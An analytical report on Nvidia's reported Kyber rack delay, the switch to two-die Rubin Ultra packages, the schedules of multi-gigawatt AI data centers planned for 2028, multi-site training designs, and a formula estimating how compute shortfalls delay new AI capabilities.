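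In October 2026, Nvidia signed an agreement to expand production capacity for these optical parts 15-fold by mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The added capacity may bring large optical domains sooner, but it doesn't solve the problem of attaching the parts reliably to a switch.

| System | Packages in one domain | Plan in March 2026 | Reported position in late 2026 |
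|---|---|---|---|
| One Oberon rack, Rubin | 72 | 2026 | Shipping |
| One Oberon rack, Rubin Ultra | 72 | 2027 | Still planned, with two dies per package |
| Two Oberon racks back to back | 144 | Not announced | Cancelled |
| One Kyber rack, Rubin Ultra | 144 | Second half of 2027 | 2028, which Nvidia disputes |
| Eight Oberon racks, Rubin Ultra | 576 | Low volume for testing | Delayed or low volume |

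### Two dies instead of four

Shortly before the Kyber news, reports emerged that Nvidia had also replaced the four-die Rubin Ultra package with a two-die version. Tom's Hardware attributes the change to manufacturing concerns. The Decoder's *Nvidia's Kyber NVL144 reportedly pushed back more than a year* lists the change among SemiAnalysis's findings and puts the two-die version at roughly half the compute per package. Nvidia may still intend to build four-die packages later. Tom's Hardware suggests that Rubin HPC could have four dies, because it is to have more than 50,000 of Nvidia's basic processing cores, compared with 28,672 in a two-die Rubin.

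The change makes the two best-known figures for Kyber out of date. The figure of 147 terabytes of memory came from 144 packages with about 1 terabyte each. Particle.news' *Nvidia Demos Rubin Ultra Tray With 1TB HBM4E* reports that amount for the four-die version. A package with half the dies probably has half the memory stacks, which would give the rack about 74 terabytes.

The 600-kilowatt figure was for a rack with 576 dies, and a two-die Kyber would have only 288. It would draw 300 kilowatts at the same power per die, or 450 kilowatts at the 1.6 kilowatts per die of today's Rubin racks. The higher figure is the better guide because it is based on racks that Nvidia is shipping.

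| Hardware | Compute dies | Power | High-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Kyber rack, four dies per package | 576 | 600 to 900 kW | 147 TB |
| One Kyber rack, two dies per package | 288 | 300 to 450 kW | 74 TB |
| Two Oberon racks with Rubin | 288 | 450 kW | 41 TB |

In August 2026, *Серверная ИИ-стойка Nvidia Стойка Kyber NVL144 будет иметь 340 ТБ памяти* (2026) reported that Bank of America expected a Kyber rack to have 124.4 terabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 864 gigabytes per package. (The 340 terabytes in the headline includes slower memory for the general-purpose processors.) Rubin has a third as much per package, so the bank was probably still assuming four dies. It also expected the rack to cost $41.6 million, about ten times the price of a Blackwell rack with half as many packages.

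If Kyber ships with two-die packages, it will roughly equal two Rubin racks in one cabinet, with a single domain and more memory. The existing 54-volt equipment could probably power it, since the latest version can deliver 570 kilowatts.

### From first shipment to wide use

Even on its original schedule, Kyber would have arrived too late for most of the systems training models in the first half of 2028. A four-month run that ends in mid-2028 needs its racks in place by about February, only two to eight months after Kyber's planned first shipments. Customers usually need much longer than that to get enough racks.

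Rubin shows how quickly a new generation can spread when the rack design stays the same. In its first quarter of production shipments, which ended on 25 October 2026, it brought in nearly $20 billion, or 19 per cent of Nvidia's data center revenue. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), the largest cloud companies put the systems to work in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took. By December Nvidia was making more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month.

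A 2 GW training system needs about 8,900 of these racks, so the waiting time at that rate would be:

all of Nvidia's output: 8,900 ÷ 1,000 = 9 months

a quarter of its output: 8,900 ÷ 250 = 36 months

Parts factories, rack assemblers and installers can each handle only a limited volume a month, so the first customers can have working racks more than a year before most of a large order arrives. Even if Nvidia tripled its output, a customer receiving a quarter of it would still wait a year for its order.

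A new rack design makes this worse, because a shortage of any one new part holds up the whole rack. A change in how Blackwell's dies and memory were joined hurt its early supply. SemiAnalysis reported that the manufacturer, TSMC, had to build one factory for the new method and convert part of another. Kyber needs new blades, switches and midplanes at once, so Blackwell is probably a better guide to Kyber's pace than Rubin is.

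Installation may get faster because Nvidia plans to sell Rubin racks in blocks of seven, already wired and tested. According to MarketBeat, Nvidia claims this could cut deployment at a prepared site from about six months to 14 days, though customers would still have to wait for the racks themselves. The first factory is planned to make up to 70 blocks, or 490 racks, a month.

When Kyber was due in late 2027, Nesov expected there to be enough of the racks for very large models in late 2028 or 2029. A slip of a year or more moves that to late 2029 or 2030. The time between Kyber's release and having enough racks could shrink a little if makers of the other parts use the delay to build up capacity.

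### Little change in training compute

Training compute depends on how many dies a developer can buy and power, and those dies can also go in Oberon racks. With the same dies, a gigawatt of two-die Kyber racks would deliver about as many FLOP as a gigawatt of Rubin racks. The delay would matter more if Rubin Ultra's dies turned out to be much faster or more efficient than Rubin's, but Nvidia can also put those in Oberon racks. The estimate of 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP for the largest run of mid-2028 already assumes Blackwell and Rubin racks, so it doesn't need to change.

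The move to two-die packages shouldn't reduce the total by much either. Memory and advanced packaging limit chip production, and a four-die package would have needed about as much of both as two smaller ones. The smaller package may also be easier to make without faults. But forecasts that count packages could overestimate compute if they still assume four dies per package.

Fubon Research estimates that Nvidia will supply 12.4 million data center GPUs in 2028, 1.5 times the 8.2 million in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. If the 2026 chips were all Blackwell and the 2028 chips were all Rubin, which is about 3.5 times as fast in FP8, the compute supplied would grow 5.3-fold in two years, or 2.3-fold a year. That is slightly below the recent 2.5-fold annual growth in AI chip sales. The calculation is rough, because some of the 2026 chips are already Rubin and some of the 2028 chips may be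 faster, but it doesn't depend on Kyber or four-die packages.

Supply-chain sources in Taiwan also thought the delay was unlikely to alter Nvidia's chip plans or the wider server supply chain, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). But suppliers have an interest in sounding calm, and investors reacted more strongly. Shares in the circuit-board maker Ibiden fell by as much as 10 per cent, and those of Kingboard Laminates by 18. Those falls, however, followed very large gains, and one fund manager told Bloomberg that the delay didn't necessarily mean lower spending on AI.

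When SemiAnalysis reported the delay, it was still forecasting that Nvidia's revenue from data center computing would be 20 per cent above Wall Street's estimates for the second half of fiscal 2027. In November Nvidia told investors to expect total revenue to grow by about 75 per cent in fiscal 2028, according to NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'*. That year ends in January 2028 and includes the months when Kyber should have begun to ship. Revenue can grow faster than compute if prices rise, but Nvidia would be unlikely to forecast this much growth if it expected customers to hold back their orders until Kyber arrives.

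### Slower and more expensive large models

The delay mostly affects models too big for one rack. A 100-trillion-parameter model runs about a third as fast on a pipeline of five Rubin racks as it would have on one four-die Kyber rack.

The pipeline also uses memory less efficiently. Each Rubin rack reads its share of the parameters for only the conversations passing through it at that moment, about a fifth of the total. Over a full pass, the racks spend 31 milliseconds reading parameters and 7 reading the stored context of those conversations. In the single Kyber rack, with 110 terabytes by Nesov's cautious estimate, one read of the 50 terabytes of parameters would serve all the conversations stored in the other 60. The total reading for each unit of context is:

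five Rubin racks: (31 + 7) ÷ 7 = 5.4

one four-die Kyber rack: (50 + 60) ÷ 60 = 1.8

Each token therefore requires about three times as much memory reading on the Rubin racks. The price difference would be smaller, because a company also pays for arithmetic, which is the same in both cases. It would be smaller still with a two-die Kyber. A 74-terabyte rack has only 24 terabytes left for conversations after loading the model, so its ratio of total memory to conversation memory is 3.1 and its advantage over Rubin is less than twofold.

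Rubin Ultra could recover part of the loss in 2027 without Kyber. If a two-die package has about 512 gigabytes of memory, half the original terabyte, an Oberon rack would hold 37 terabytes, compared with 20.7 for Rubin. Two such racks could hold the 100-trillion-parameter model and leave 24 terabytes for conversations. The domain would still have 72 packages, but the pipeline would be two racks long instead of five.

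### Google and AMD

Google already sells systems with the large domains that Kyber was meant to offer. Its Ironwood TPUs have much larger domains than Kyber and reached customers about two years before Kyber's reported new date. Its TPU business is also growing quickly. According to Observer, Google's parent, Alphabet, reported that sales of TPU systems contributed to a 103 per cent rise in Google Cloud's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

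The Decoder names two newer systems that could benefit from Kyber's delay, Google's TPUv8i Broadfly and AMD's MI500X. Google has the easier task, since it has already deployed large domains and would only be extending them. AMD would have to deliver a new system in large numbers before Nvidia does. If its first racks shipped in late 2027 and followed the same slow build-up, most customers would probably not have them in quantity until late 2028 or 2029. That would still be up to a year ahead of Kyber, but too late for most models trained in the first half of 2028.

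## Can sites of several gigawatts be running by 2028?

Two sites with more than 1 gigawatt of IT power are already running, and three of 1.6 to 2.3 gigawatts are due by mid-2028. There is no good evidence that any site will reach 5 gigawatts in 2028. A developer who wants much more than 2 gigawatts for one training run will probably have to connect several sites, which looks feasible but is untested at that scale.

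### What is running now

In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, the Memphis site owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest AI data center, with about 946 megawatts of IT power. Amazon's New Carlisle campus overtook it in October with 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026). By the end of November, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 first again with 1,246 megawatts. OpenAI's Abilene site was third with 824 megawatts, its full planned size.

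Epoch AI calculates these figures from the number of chips if it knows that number, and otherwise from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts about 80 per cent of the estimates within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. To get the power of the whole site, Epoch AI usually multiplies by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for everyone else. These factors are well above the 1.08 of an efficient site because they describe peak demand, when cooling uses the most power. With the factor of 1.4, Colossus 2 would need about 1.7 gigawatts at its peak.

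Colossus 2 reached 946 megawatts by June 2026, less than 16 months after work began. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) dates the first land clearing, next to an existing building, to February 2025. The site had 239 megawatts by October 2025 and 490 by April 2026. Abilene took about two and a half years to reach 824 megawatts and finished roughly a month later than Epoch AI had expected in April 2026.

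The 99 sites that Epoch AI covers have a combined IT power of 15.7 gigawatts, or 20.4 gigawatts with cooling and other overheads. The International Energy Agency has a similar total. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the agency's *World Energy Outlook 2026* counts 93 large "AI factories" under construction or expanding. Their capacity grew from under 2 gigawatts to 17 in two years and would reach 50 on completion. The sites average about 180 megawatts now and would average 540 when finished, so a 2-gigawatt site is far larger than most.

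The agreement is reassuring, although both organisations rely on satellite images and may make some of the same mistakes. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* warns that companies will not complete every project. The 50 gigawatts is best read as the sites' combined total if nothing goes wrong.

### The largest sites planned for 2028

The table lists the main candidates for a very large run, with Epoch AI's estimates of IT power.

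| Site | Chip owner and users | Now | Planned | Expected | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI; Anthropic and Cursor also use it | 1,246 MW | 1,531 MW | February 2027 | Added 300 MW between June and November 2026 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 0 | 1,632 MW | January 2028 | Two buildings had roofs in April 2026 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon; Anthropic uses it | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW | March 2028 | Added 127 MW in October 2026 |
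| Fairwater, Wisconsin | Microsoft; OpenAI probably uses it | 369 MW | 2,263 MW | May 2028 | Builders were levelling ground for nine more buildings in May 2026 |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle; for OpenAI | 0 | 1,750 MW | December 2028 | Structural work in June 2026; power plant still lacks an air permit |
| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle; for OpenAI | 0 | 1,400 MW | Late 2028 | Roofing on the first building in April 2026 |

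The dates matter as much as the sizes. A four-month run that ends in mid-2028 has to start by about the beginning of March, which rules out the last three sites at full size. The type of chip matters too. A run of 2e28 to 5e28 FLOP in FP8, the range projected for mid-2028, needs the equivalent of 2.4 million to 6 million H100s for four months at 40 per cent utilisation. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) expects Hyperion to have 4.1 million, because it will open with newer chips. If Meta gave the whole site to one run, the total would be:

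4.14 million × 1.98e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 1.04e7 seconds = 3.4e28 FLOP

Colossus 2 will have nearly as much power, but because it uses Blackwell chips, it will have only 1.8 million H100 equivalents and would produce 1.5e28 FLOP in the same time. New Carlisle, with about 1.7 million, would produce 1.4e28. Hyperion is therefore the only site in the table that could finish a run in the projected range by mid-2028 on its own. If Meta had to fill it with Blackwell chips, it would produce about 1.6e28 FLOP and also fall short.

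Fairwater is the largest site on Epoch AI's list, but its schedule has slipped. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected it to draw 3.3 gigawatts by late 2027 (*Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles*, 2025). Microsoft then replaced part of the design, and the current estimate corresponds to about 2.7 gigawatts with cooling, in May 2028. That date is based more on an assumption that construction takes two years after the ground is levelled than on a reported schedule (Epoch AI, *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, 2026). The site should have 737 megawatts from February 2027 until May 2028. Microsoft did open the first building early, according to w.media's *Microsoft’s US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*.

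There is much less evidence that a 5-gigawatt site will be running by 2028. Meta says that Hyperion will eventually reach that size, and in March 2026 it ordered ten gas-fired power plants for the campus, more than triple its first plan (Blum, 2026, *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*). The Next Web's *Meta’s $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana* puts their combined output above 7 gigawatts, which would be enough for a site of that size. But in September Epoch AI still saw no concrete evidence of a 5-gigawatt data center there. The power company's first three turbines, which total 2.3 gigawatts, are due around January 2028. The developer Crusoe has said that a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts, but it has given no reason to expect that by 2028.

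### What holds sites up

The grid is the slowest part. Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts take over 55 months to process, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*. A company that wanted such a connection in January 2028 would have had to apply by mid-2023. New transmission lines can take even longer. Tom's Hardware, citing the IEA, says that a renewable power plant takes one to five years and transmission work three to five times as long.

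*A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) describes how the gap arose. Data center power has grown by an average of 19 per cent a year since 2000, while American grid capacity has grown by 2 per cent. Rob Gramlich, a grid consultant, told Arshad that utilities "got out of practice" during roughly 25 years when demand barely rose.

*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of an IEA report, gives waiting times of two to three years for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers are reluctant to build many new factories in case demand falls. A transformer ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive between late 2028 and late 2029, and a turbine in late 2031. Sites due to be running in early 2028 therefore depend almost entirely on equipment that companies have already ordered, and longer waits will mostly affect sites due in 2029 or later.

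The same is true of most local opposition, because a site that still lacked local approval in November 2026 was unlikely to host a run in early 2028 anyway. Opposition can do more damage to a site under construction that still needs a permit for its power plant or pipeline. On 3 November 2026, American voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. More than 1,000 communities tried to impose temporary bans or other restrictions that year, according to Financial Times research reported in Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. One cause of the opposition is fear of higher bills. Arshad reports a Cornell study of four grids, which found that data centers paid only 38 per cent of the infrastructure costs their growth caused in 2025.

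Financing is a bigger risk for new developers than for the companies whose sites are most likely to be ready first. SB Energy, a SoftBank company, is building a 1.2-gigawatt Stargate site in Milam County, Texas. The company has never completed a data center, needs $174 billion to meet its contracts, and has postponed its stock market listing. Some leases let the customer leave if the building is late, so a developer that falls behind can lose its tenant and its lenders.

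Labour shortages are a frequent complaint, though there is no comparable waiting time for labour. The Week's *Data centers* lists worker shortages among the causes of delay and reports that first-time developers are building almost half of the American pipeline. These developers probably find it harder than Microsoft or Meta do to hire experienced contractors.

### Project Jupiter

The Stargate site in New Mexico, also called Project Jupiter, shows how a company can avoid one queue and end up in another. The site will not connect to the grid. Oracle (2026) announced in April that up to 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells would replace the gas turbines and diesel generators in the original plan. Oracle no longer has to obtain turbines, and fuel cells pollute less because they turn gas into electricity without burning it, but the site still needs gas.

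The gas was to come through a new pipeline about 17 miles long. State regulators refused it twice, and its start date slipped from August 2026 to February 2027, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026). Wheatley's *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center* (2026) reports that Oracle sent the notice in September. A force majeure notice invokes a contract clause for events outside a company's control. This one could let Oracle defer certain payments if the campus is late, according to Asianet Newsable's *BE Stock Eyes Best Month Since April*. Oracle said the project was still on schedule, so the notice is better evidence that Oracle wanted protection from a delay than that it had accepted one.

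Oracle is considering having gas delivered by truck, at about four times the pipeline price, as it has done for more than a year at a site near Salt Lake City. If the campus draws 2 gigawatts, the fuel cells convert half the energy in the gas, and pipeline gas costs $3 per million British thermal units, the gas would cost about $360 million a year by pipeline and $1.4 billion by truck. The extra $1.1 billion is only about 7 per cent of the annual cost of the campus's computing in Epoch AI's model, so the price alone would not rule out trucks. The quantity is a harder problem, because the campus would need almost 7,000 tonnes of gas a day, or about 700 deliveries at 10 tonnes per truck. Trucks could supply the first building, but they look impractical for the whole campus.

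The fuel cells also need an air permit, and the company that builds them can't start without it. Ashraf reports in *OpenAI-Linked Oracle Data Center Reportedly Faces Fresh Power Permit Delay* that in November the company gave up its right to a decision by the 23rd because the state might have refused the permit. The state scheduled a public hearing for early December. The companies have offered to cap the fuel cells' output, which would cut permitted emissions by about 35 per cent.

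Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) arrived at December 2028 by adding a year to the date in one of Jupiter's permits. That extra year may cover the pipeline's six-month delay, but a refused air permit could easily use up the rest. Either way, Jupiter will be too late for a run that ends in 2028.

### How many projects are late?

Several estimates suggest that a third to two-thirds of planned data centers will open late or not at all. The estimates are hard to compare because they count different things.

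The figure of 30 to 50 per cent is a forecast by Currence, an energy intelligence firm that tracks 777 announced sites of more than 50 megawatts (Patrizio, 2026, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*). Developers had scheduled about 16 gigawatts to open in 2026, and Currence expects 30 to 50 per cent of that not to open by the end of the year. The forecast covers only that year's openings, so a site that opens in January 2027 counts as having missed the date.

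Currence's own data suggest an even worse result than its forecast. In July only about 5 of the 16 gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no visible progress. A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build, so if those figures are right, nearly 70 per cent of the capacity should miss the date. Either Currence overlooks some construction or its forecast is too optimistic. The record for 2025 is more reliable. Over a quarter of the capacity expected that year missed its date, and developers quietly postponed another 10 per cent of projects.

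The 35 per cent figure is the share of the whole planned American pipeline that analysts at the research firm Bernstein consider credible, whatever the opening date, so it may include projects that open late. Hindustan Times relays it from the Financial Times. Goldman Sachs estimates that only half of planned capacity may materialise in the near term, The Week reports. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Arshad that she expects 50 to 60 per cent of projects to exceed the one to two years that developers allow. Her estimate is a share of projects, not capacity, so a small site counts as much as Hyperion.

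None of these discounts applies directly to the sites in the table. Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and the project has a significant chance of completion, which already excludes most of the projects Bernstein doubts. The greater risk is that the listed sites will be late, and Burke's figure and the 2025 record are more useful for judging that risk.

Lists of cancelled projects can also mislead, because another company may take over the site. OpenAI had planned to expand Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts but decided to put that capacity elsewhere, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Microsoft then took over the adjacent 900-megawatt site, which Epoch AI expected to be running by November 2027.

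### Power without waiting for the grid

Companies with the largest plans increasingly intend to generate their own electricity. Currence finds that sites with on-site or mixed power make up fewer than 10 per cent of announced projects but nearly half of announced capacity. Uptime Institute's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) reports that the largest proposals are for off-grid campuses of several gigawatts.

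Companies were building only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power, or 8 per cent, according to *The IEA Weighs in*. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that many of the gas projects are still at an early stage. An off-grid site has to install more generators than it normally needs, because it can't draw on the grid when some fail. It also depends on its fuel supply, as Jupiter does.

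On-site gas has worked best as a bridge to grid power. It lets a company start training before the grid connection is complete and keep the generators as backup afterwards. To start Colossus 2 quickly, xAI placed turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. The first Colossus also began on its own generators. It now takes power from the grid when demand is low and runs its generators at peak times.

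Flexible demand could free far more power in the next two years than new generators can add. Utilities build the grid for a few hours of extreme demand, so much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Norris and colleagues (2025), whose study Epoch AI cites, found that the American grid could take 76 gigawatts of new data centers if they reduced their load for about 22 hours a year. Even if all 22 hours fell within a 120-day training run, the run would lose less than 1 per cent of its time. Batteries could cover some of those hours, but slowing the chips is cheaper, since a 2-gigawatt site would need 4 gigawatt-hours of storage to get through a two-hour peak.

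The 76 gigawatts are scattered across the country. A utility with 500 megawatts to spare can't meet the needs of a 2-gigawatt site, and very few places have 2 gigawatts to spare. Flexible demand is therefore most useful to a company that can split its training run across several sites.

### One run across many sites

Epoch AI has worked out what such a run might look like at 10 gigawatts. The design uses 23 sites, though the article's subtitle mentions a dozen. Each site is beside an American gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity, and about 4,800 kilometres of fibre connect them in a ring that reaches from Illinois to Philadelphia and Georgia. The 51,000 Blackwell racks would perform 5e28 FLOP in 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation.

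Every site keeps a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch before the sites combine their corrections. Epoch AI assumes a model with 72 trillion total parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. The time available for each batch is:

2,000 trillion ÷ 1.1 billion = 1.8 million batches

8.64 million seconds ÷ 1.8 million = 4.8 seconds per batch

To lengthen the run by no more than 5 per cent, the sites have to exchange their corrections in about a quarter of a second. A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre. Most of the remaining time goes on sending the data, at 16 bits per parameter:

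72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6e15 bits per second = 0.19 seconds

The connection therefore has to carry 6 petabits a second in each direction, 30 times the capacity of Marea, a large transatlantic cable. It would need about 120 pairs of fibres. Epoch AI estimates that the fibre would cost $290 million to buy and bury and the switches $120 million, or $410 million in all. The data center buildings would cost about $90 billion and the racks another $150 billion, so the network would add less than 0.2 per cent to that total.

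The sites could use much less bandwidth if they exchanged one batch's corrections while computing the next. They would then have the full 4.8 seconds for the exchange, and 240 terabits a second would be enough, the same as in Nesov's 2-gigawatt example. But the corrections would always arrive one step late, which may make training less effective.

Batch size is the weakest point in the design. Beyond a certain size, enlarging the batches adds little to what the model learns, and Epoch AI extrapolated its batch size of 1.1 billion tokens from much smaller experiments. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with batches of at most 63 million tokens. At that size, each batch would take only 0.27 seconds to compute, and a 0.22-second exchange after each one would make the run about 80 per cent longer.

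Epoch AI itself also objects that more sites and longer connections mean more things that can fail, and that the company would need permits for buildings and fibre in many states. It shares Nesov's view that a single campus leaves more room for new training methods. The power plants are another problem. The one with the most spare capacity runs only at peak demand, when the grid needs it, so it produces only 2 per cent of its possible output over a year. Epoch AI accepts that these particular plants are unlikely to be available. It expects companies to prefer one large campus if they can get enough power for it.

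A smaller version is more realistic for 2028. Nvidia has trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft is connecting its regional campuses to work as one distributed supercomputer, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. By late 2027 it should have the equivalent of about 0.8 million H100s at its Fairwater site in Atlanta, 0.9 million in Wisconsin and 1.5 million at the former Abilene expansion. Together they could perform 2.6e28 FLOP in four months at 40 per cent utilisation. That would put Microsoft or OpenAI within the range projected for mid-2028, even without the nine unfinished buildings in Wisconsin, if all three sites are on the network and Microsoft can spare them.

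### 1, 2 or 5 gigawatts

A training run using 1 gigawatt is very likely in 2028. Two sites already have that much power, and at least three more should pass 1 gigawatt by the middle of the year. The main obstacle is that the chips are shared, since three companies use Colossus 2 and most developers also need their chips to serve customers. However, a 1-gigawatt run would reach even the bottom of the projected range only if it used Rubin racks.

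A training run on roughly 2 gigawatts is more likely than not at some point in 2028, but the chance of one by mid-year is close to 50 per cent. Hyperion, New Carlisle and Fairwater are all due to reach between 1.6 and 2.3 gigawatts by May. If each had a 55 per cent chance of being late, in line with Burke's estimate, and the delays were unrelated, the chance of all three being late would be 17 per cent. The actual chance is higher because their builders compete for the same equipment and workers. The owner of whichever site is ready must also be willing to use nearly all of it to train one model. Fairwater, the only one above 2 gigawatts of IT power, could not finish a four-month run at full size before September.

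A 5-gigawatt training run in 2028 is very unlikely. It would take more than twice the power of the largest site on Epoch AI's list. OpenAI's seven Stargate sites add up to over 9 gigawatts, including cooling, but five of them are due in the last quarter of 2028, so a run across them would end in 2029 even if every site opened on time.

These schedules support the lower and middle parts of the projected range for mid-2028 better than the top. One site could produce up to about 3.4e28 FLOP if Hyperion opens on time with Rubin chips. A run of 5e28 FLOP would need two or more of the largest sites working together.

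## How far would delays push back new capabilities?

A developer that trains on 2 GW in 2028 instead of 5 GW would probably reach the same level of capability three to seven months later than planned. The delay would be closer to three months if algorithms keep improving at their usual pace, and closer to seven if their improvement also depends on compute. If compute growth slowed for a long time, it could delay capabilities by years, because the shortfall would widen every year.

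### From a powered site to a released model

No developer has published a full schedule from construction to release. The durations in the table combine construction records, Nvidia's claims about installation and the projected lengths of training runs. The time for final testing is an assumption.

| Step | Duration | What it has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Over 4 years for a large new grid connection, less with on-site generators | Permits and equipment |
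| Building and cooling | 1 to 2 years | Land and permits |
| Delivery of the racks | 9 months or more for 2 GW | Chips and memory |
| Installation | 2 weeks to 6 months | Power, building and racks |
| Main training run | 3 to 4 months | Enough working racks |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 to 6 weeks per 1,000 updates | The main run |
| Final testing and release | 1 to 3 months (assumed) | A finished model |

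Work on the power supply, the building and the racks can happen at the same time, and installation begins when the last of the three is ready. If a building is six months late and its racks are nine months late, training starts nine months late, not fifteen. From installation onwards, each step depends on the one before, so delays add up. These later steps take about 5 months in total using the shortest duration for each, and about 15 using the longest.

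Developers can reduce a delay by starting with part of the hardware. Suppose half the racks for a four-month run arrive two months late. In those two months, the other half can do the work the full system would do in one month, which leaves three months of work for the full system. The run ends one month late instead of two, provided the training software can add racks partway through.

Some post-training work can also start early. Epoch AI notes that good practice tasks take time to design. Engineers can write them and try out methods on smaller models during the main run, but they can't finish post-training until the large model exists. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training in 2026 for safety reasons, although the hardware was ready.

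A late site can set a developer back by less than the full delay, because the developer can train a smaller model on the hardware it already has. The setback is then the time by which the smaller model lags behind the planned one. If the delay is shorter than that lag, waiting for the site is better.

### A formula for the delay

Suppose training compute grows by a factor of g each year. Suppose also that algorithms improve by a factor of a, meaning that the same result takes a times less training compute each year. Effective compute then grows by g × a a year. A run that is s times smaller than planned falls behind by the time effective compute takes to grow s-fold:

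delay in years = ln s ÷ (ln g + ln a)

For 2 GW in place of 5 GW, s is 2.5. With g at 4.5, the middle of the usual range for compute growth, the delay is:

no algorithmic gain: 0.916 ÷ 1.504 = 0.61 years, or 7 months

a = 3: 0.916 ÷ (1.504 + 1.099) = 0.35 years, or 4 months

a = 6: 0.916 ÷ (1.504 + 1.792) = 0.28 years, or 3 months

The length of the delay depends on how fast compute grows while the developer is catching up. If chip supply holds compute growth to 2.5 times a year from 2029, the same shortfall delays new capabilities by 12 months without algorithmic gains and by 5 to 6 months with a threefold gain. A shortfall in 2029 or 2030 would therefore cause a longer delay than one of the same size in 2027.

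Test scores allow a rough check. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many AI tests into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates from Epoch AI's data that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.72. A 2.5-fold shortfall in compute would therefore lower a model's score by about 6 points. The paper also reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet of February 2025. At most 19 months separate the two models, so Anthropic's scores rose by at least 10 points a year, and 6 points correspond to seven months of progress or less. The formula with a threefold algorithmic gain implies 17 points a year, which gives the four-month figure.

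### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of the yearly gain range from less than twofold to 60-fold, partly because they measure different things. The MIT researcher Hans Gundlach estimates a gain of about 1.6-fold in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holding the data and model size fixed. His estimate excludes better training data, which may account for most of the progress. For the main training stage, Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold gain that Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of about threefold to fourfold, including one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

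Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes post-training and estimates 3.5, with a 95 per cent range from 1.9 to 37. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho raises his best guess to 10, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. He stresses that the evidence is poor because developers rarely disclose the compute behind recent models.

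The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with AI risk. The paper measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on the answers of better models, so 60× per year is probably too high for a developer at the frontier.

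| Estimate | Gain per year | Delay from using 2 GW instead of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 5.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 4.2 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 4.0 months |
| Ho, 2026 | 10 times (2 to 50) | 2.9 months (5.0 to 2.0) |
| MIRI | 60 times | 2.0 months |

The highest rate is almost 40 times the lowest, but the delays differ by less than a factor of 3 because the formula uses logarithms. Better estimates of algorithmic progress would therefore change the answer by only a few months.

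AI tools may already be shortening these delays by speeding up research. According to the website Globaia, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It attributed about 80 per cent of the speedup to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. If the overall pace of progress doubles, any given shortfall delays new capabilities by half as long, so a four-month delay becomes a two-month one.

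### Does algorithmic progress need compute?

The formula assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate however much compute a developer has. This is doubtful, because researchers need compute to test their ideas. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to final training runs or serving users. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute that year and experiments took the rest.

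With those shares, a developer could protect its final training run from a shortage by cutting experiments. Suppose a company planned to use 90 units of compute for experiments and 10 for the final run, but received only 40. It could still complete the final run, but would have only 30 units left for experiments. The next model would arrive on time, but the one after it would have fewer new ideas to build on.

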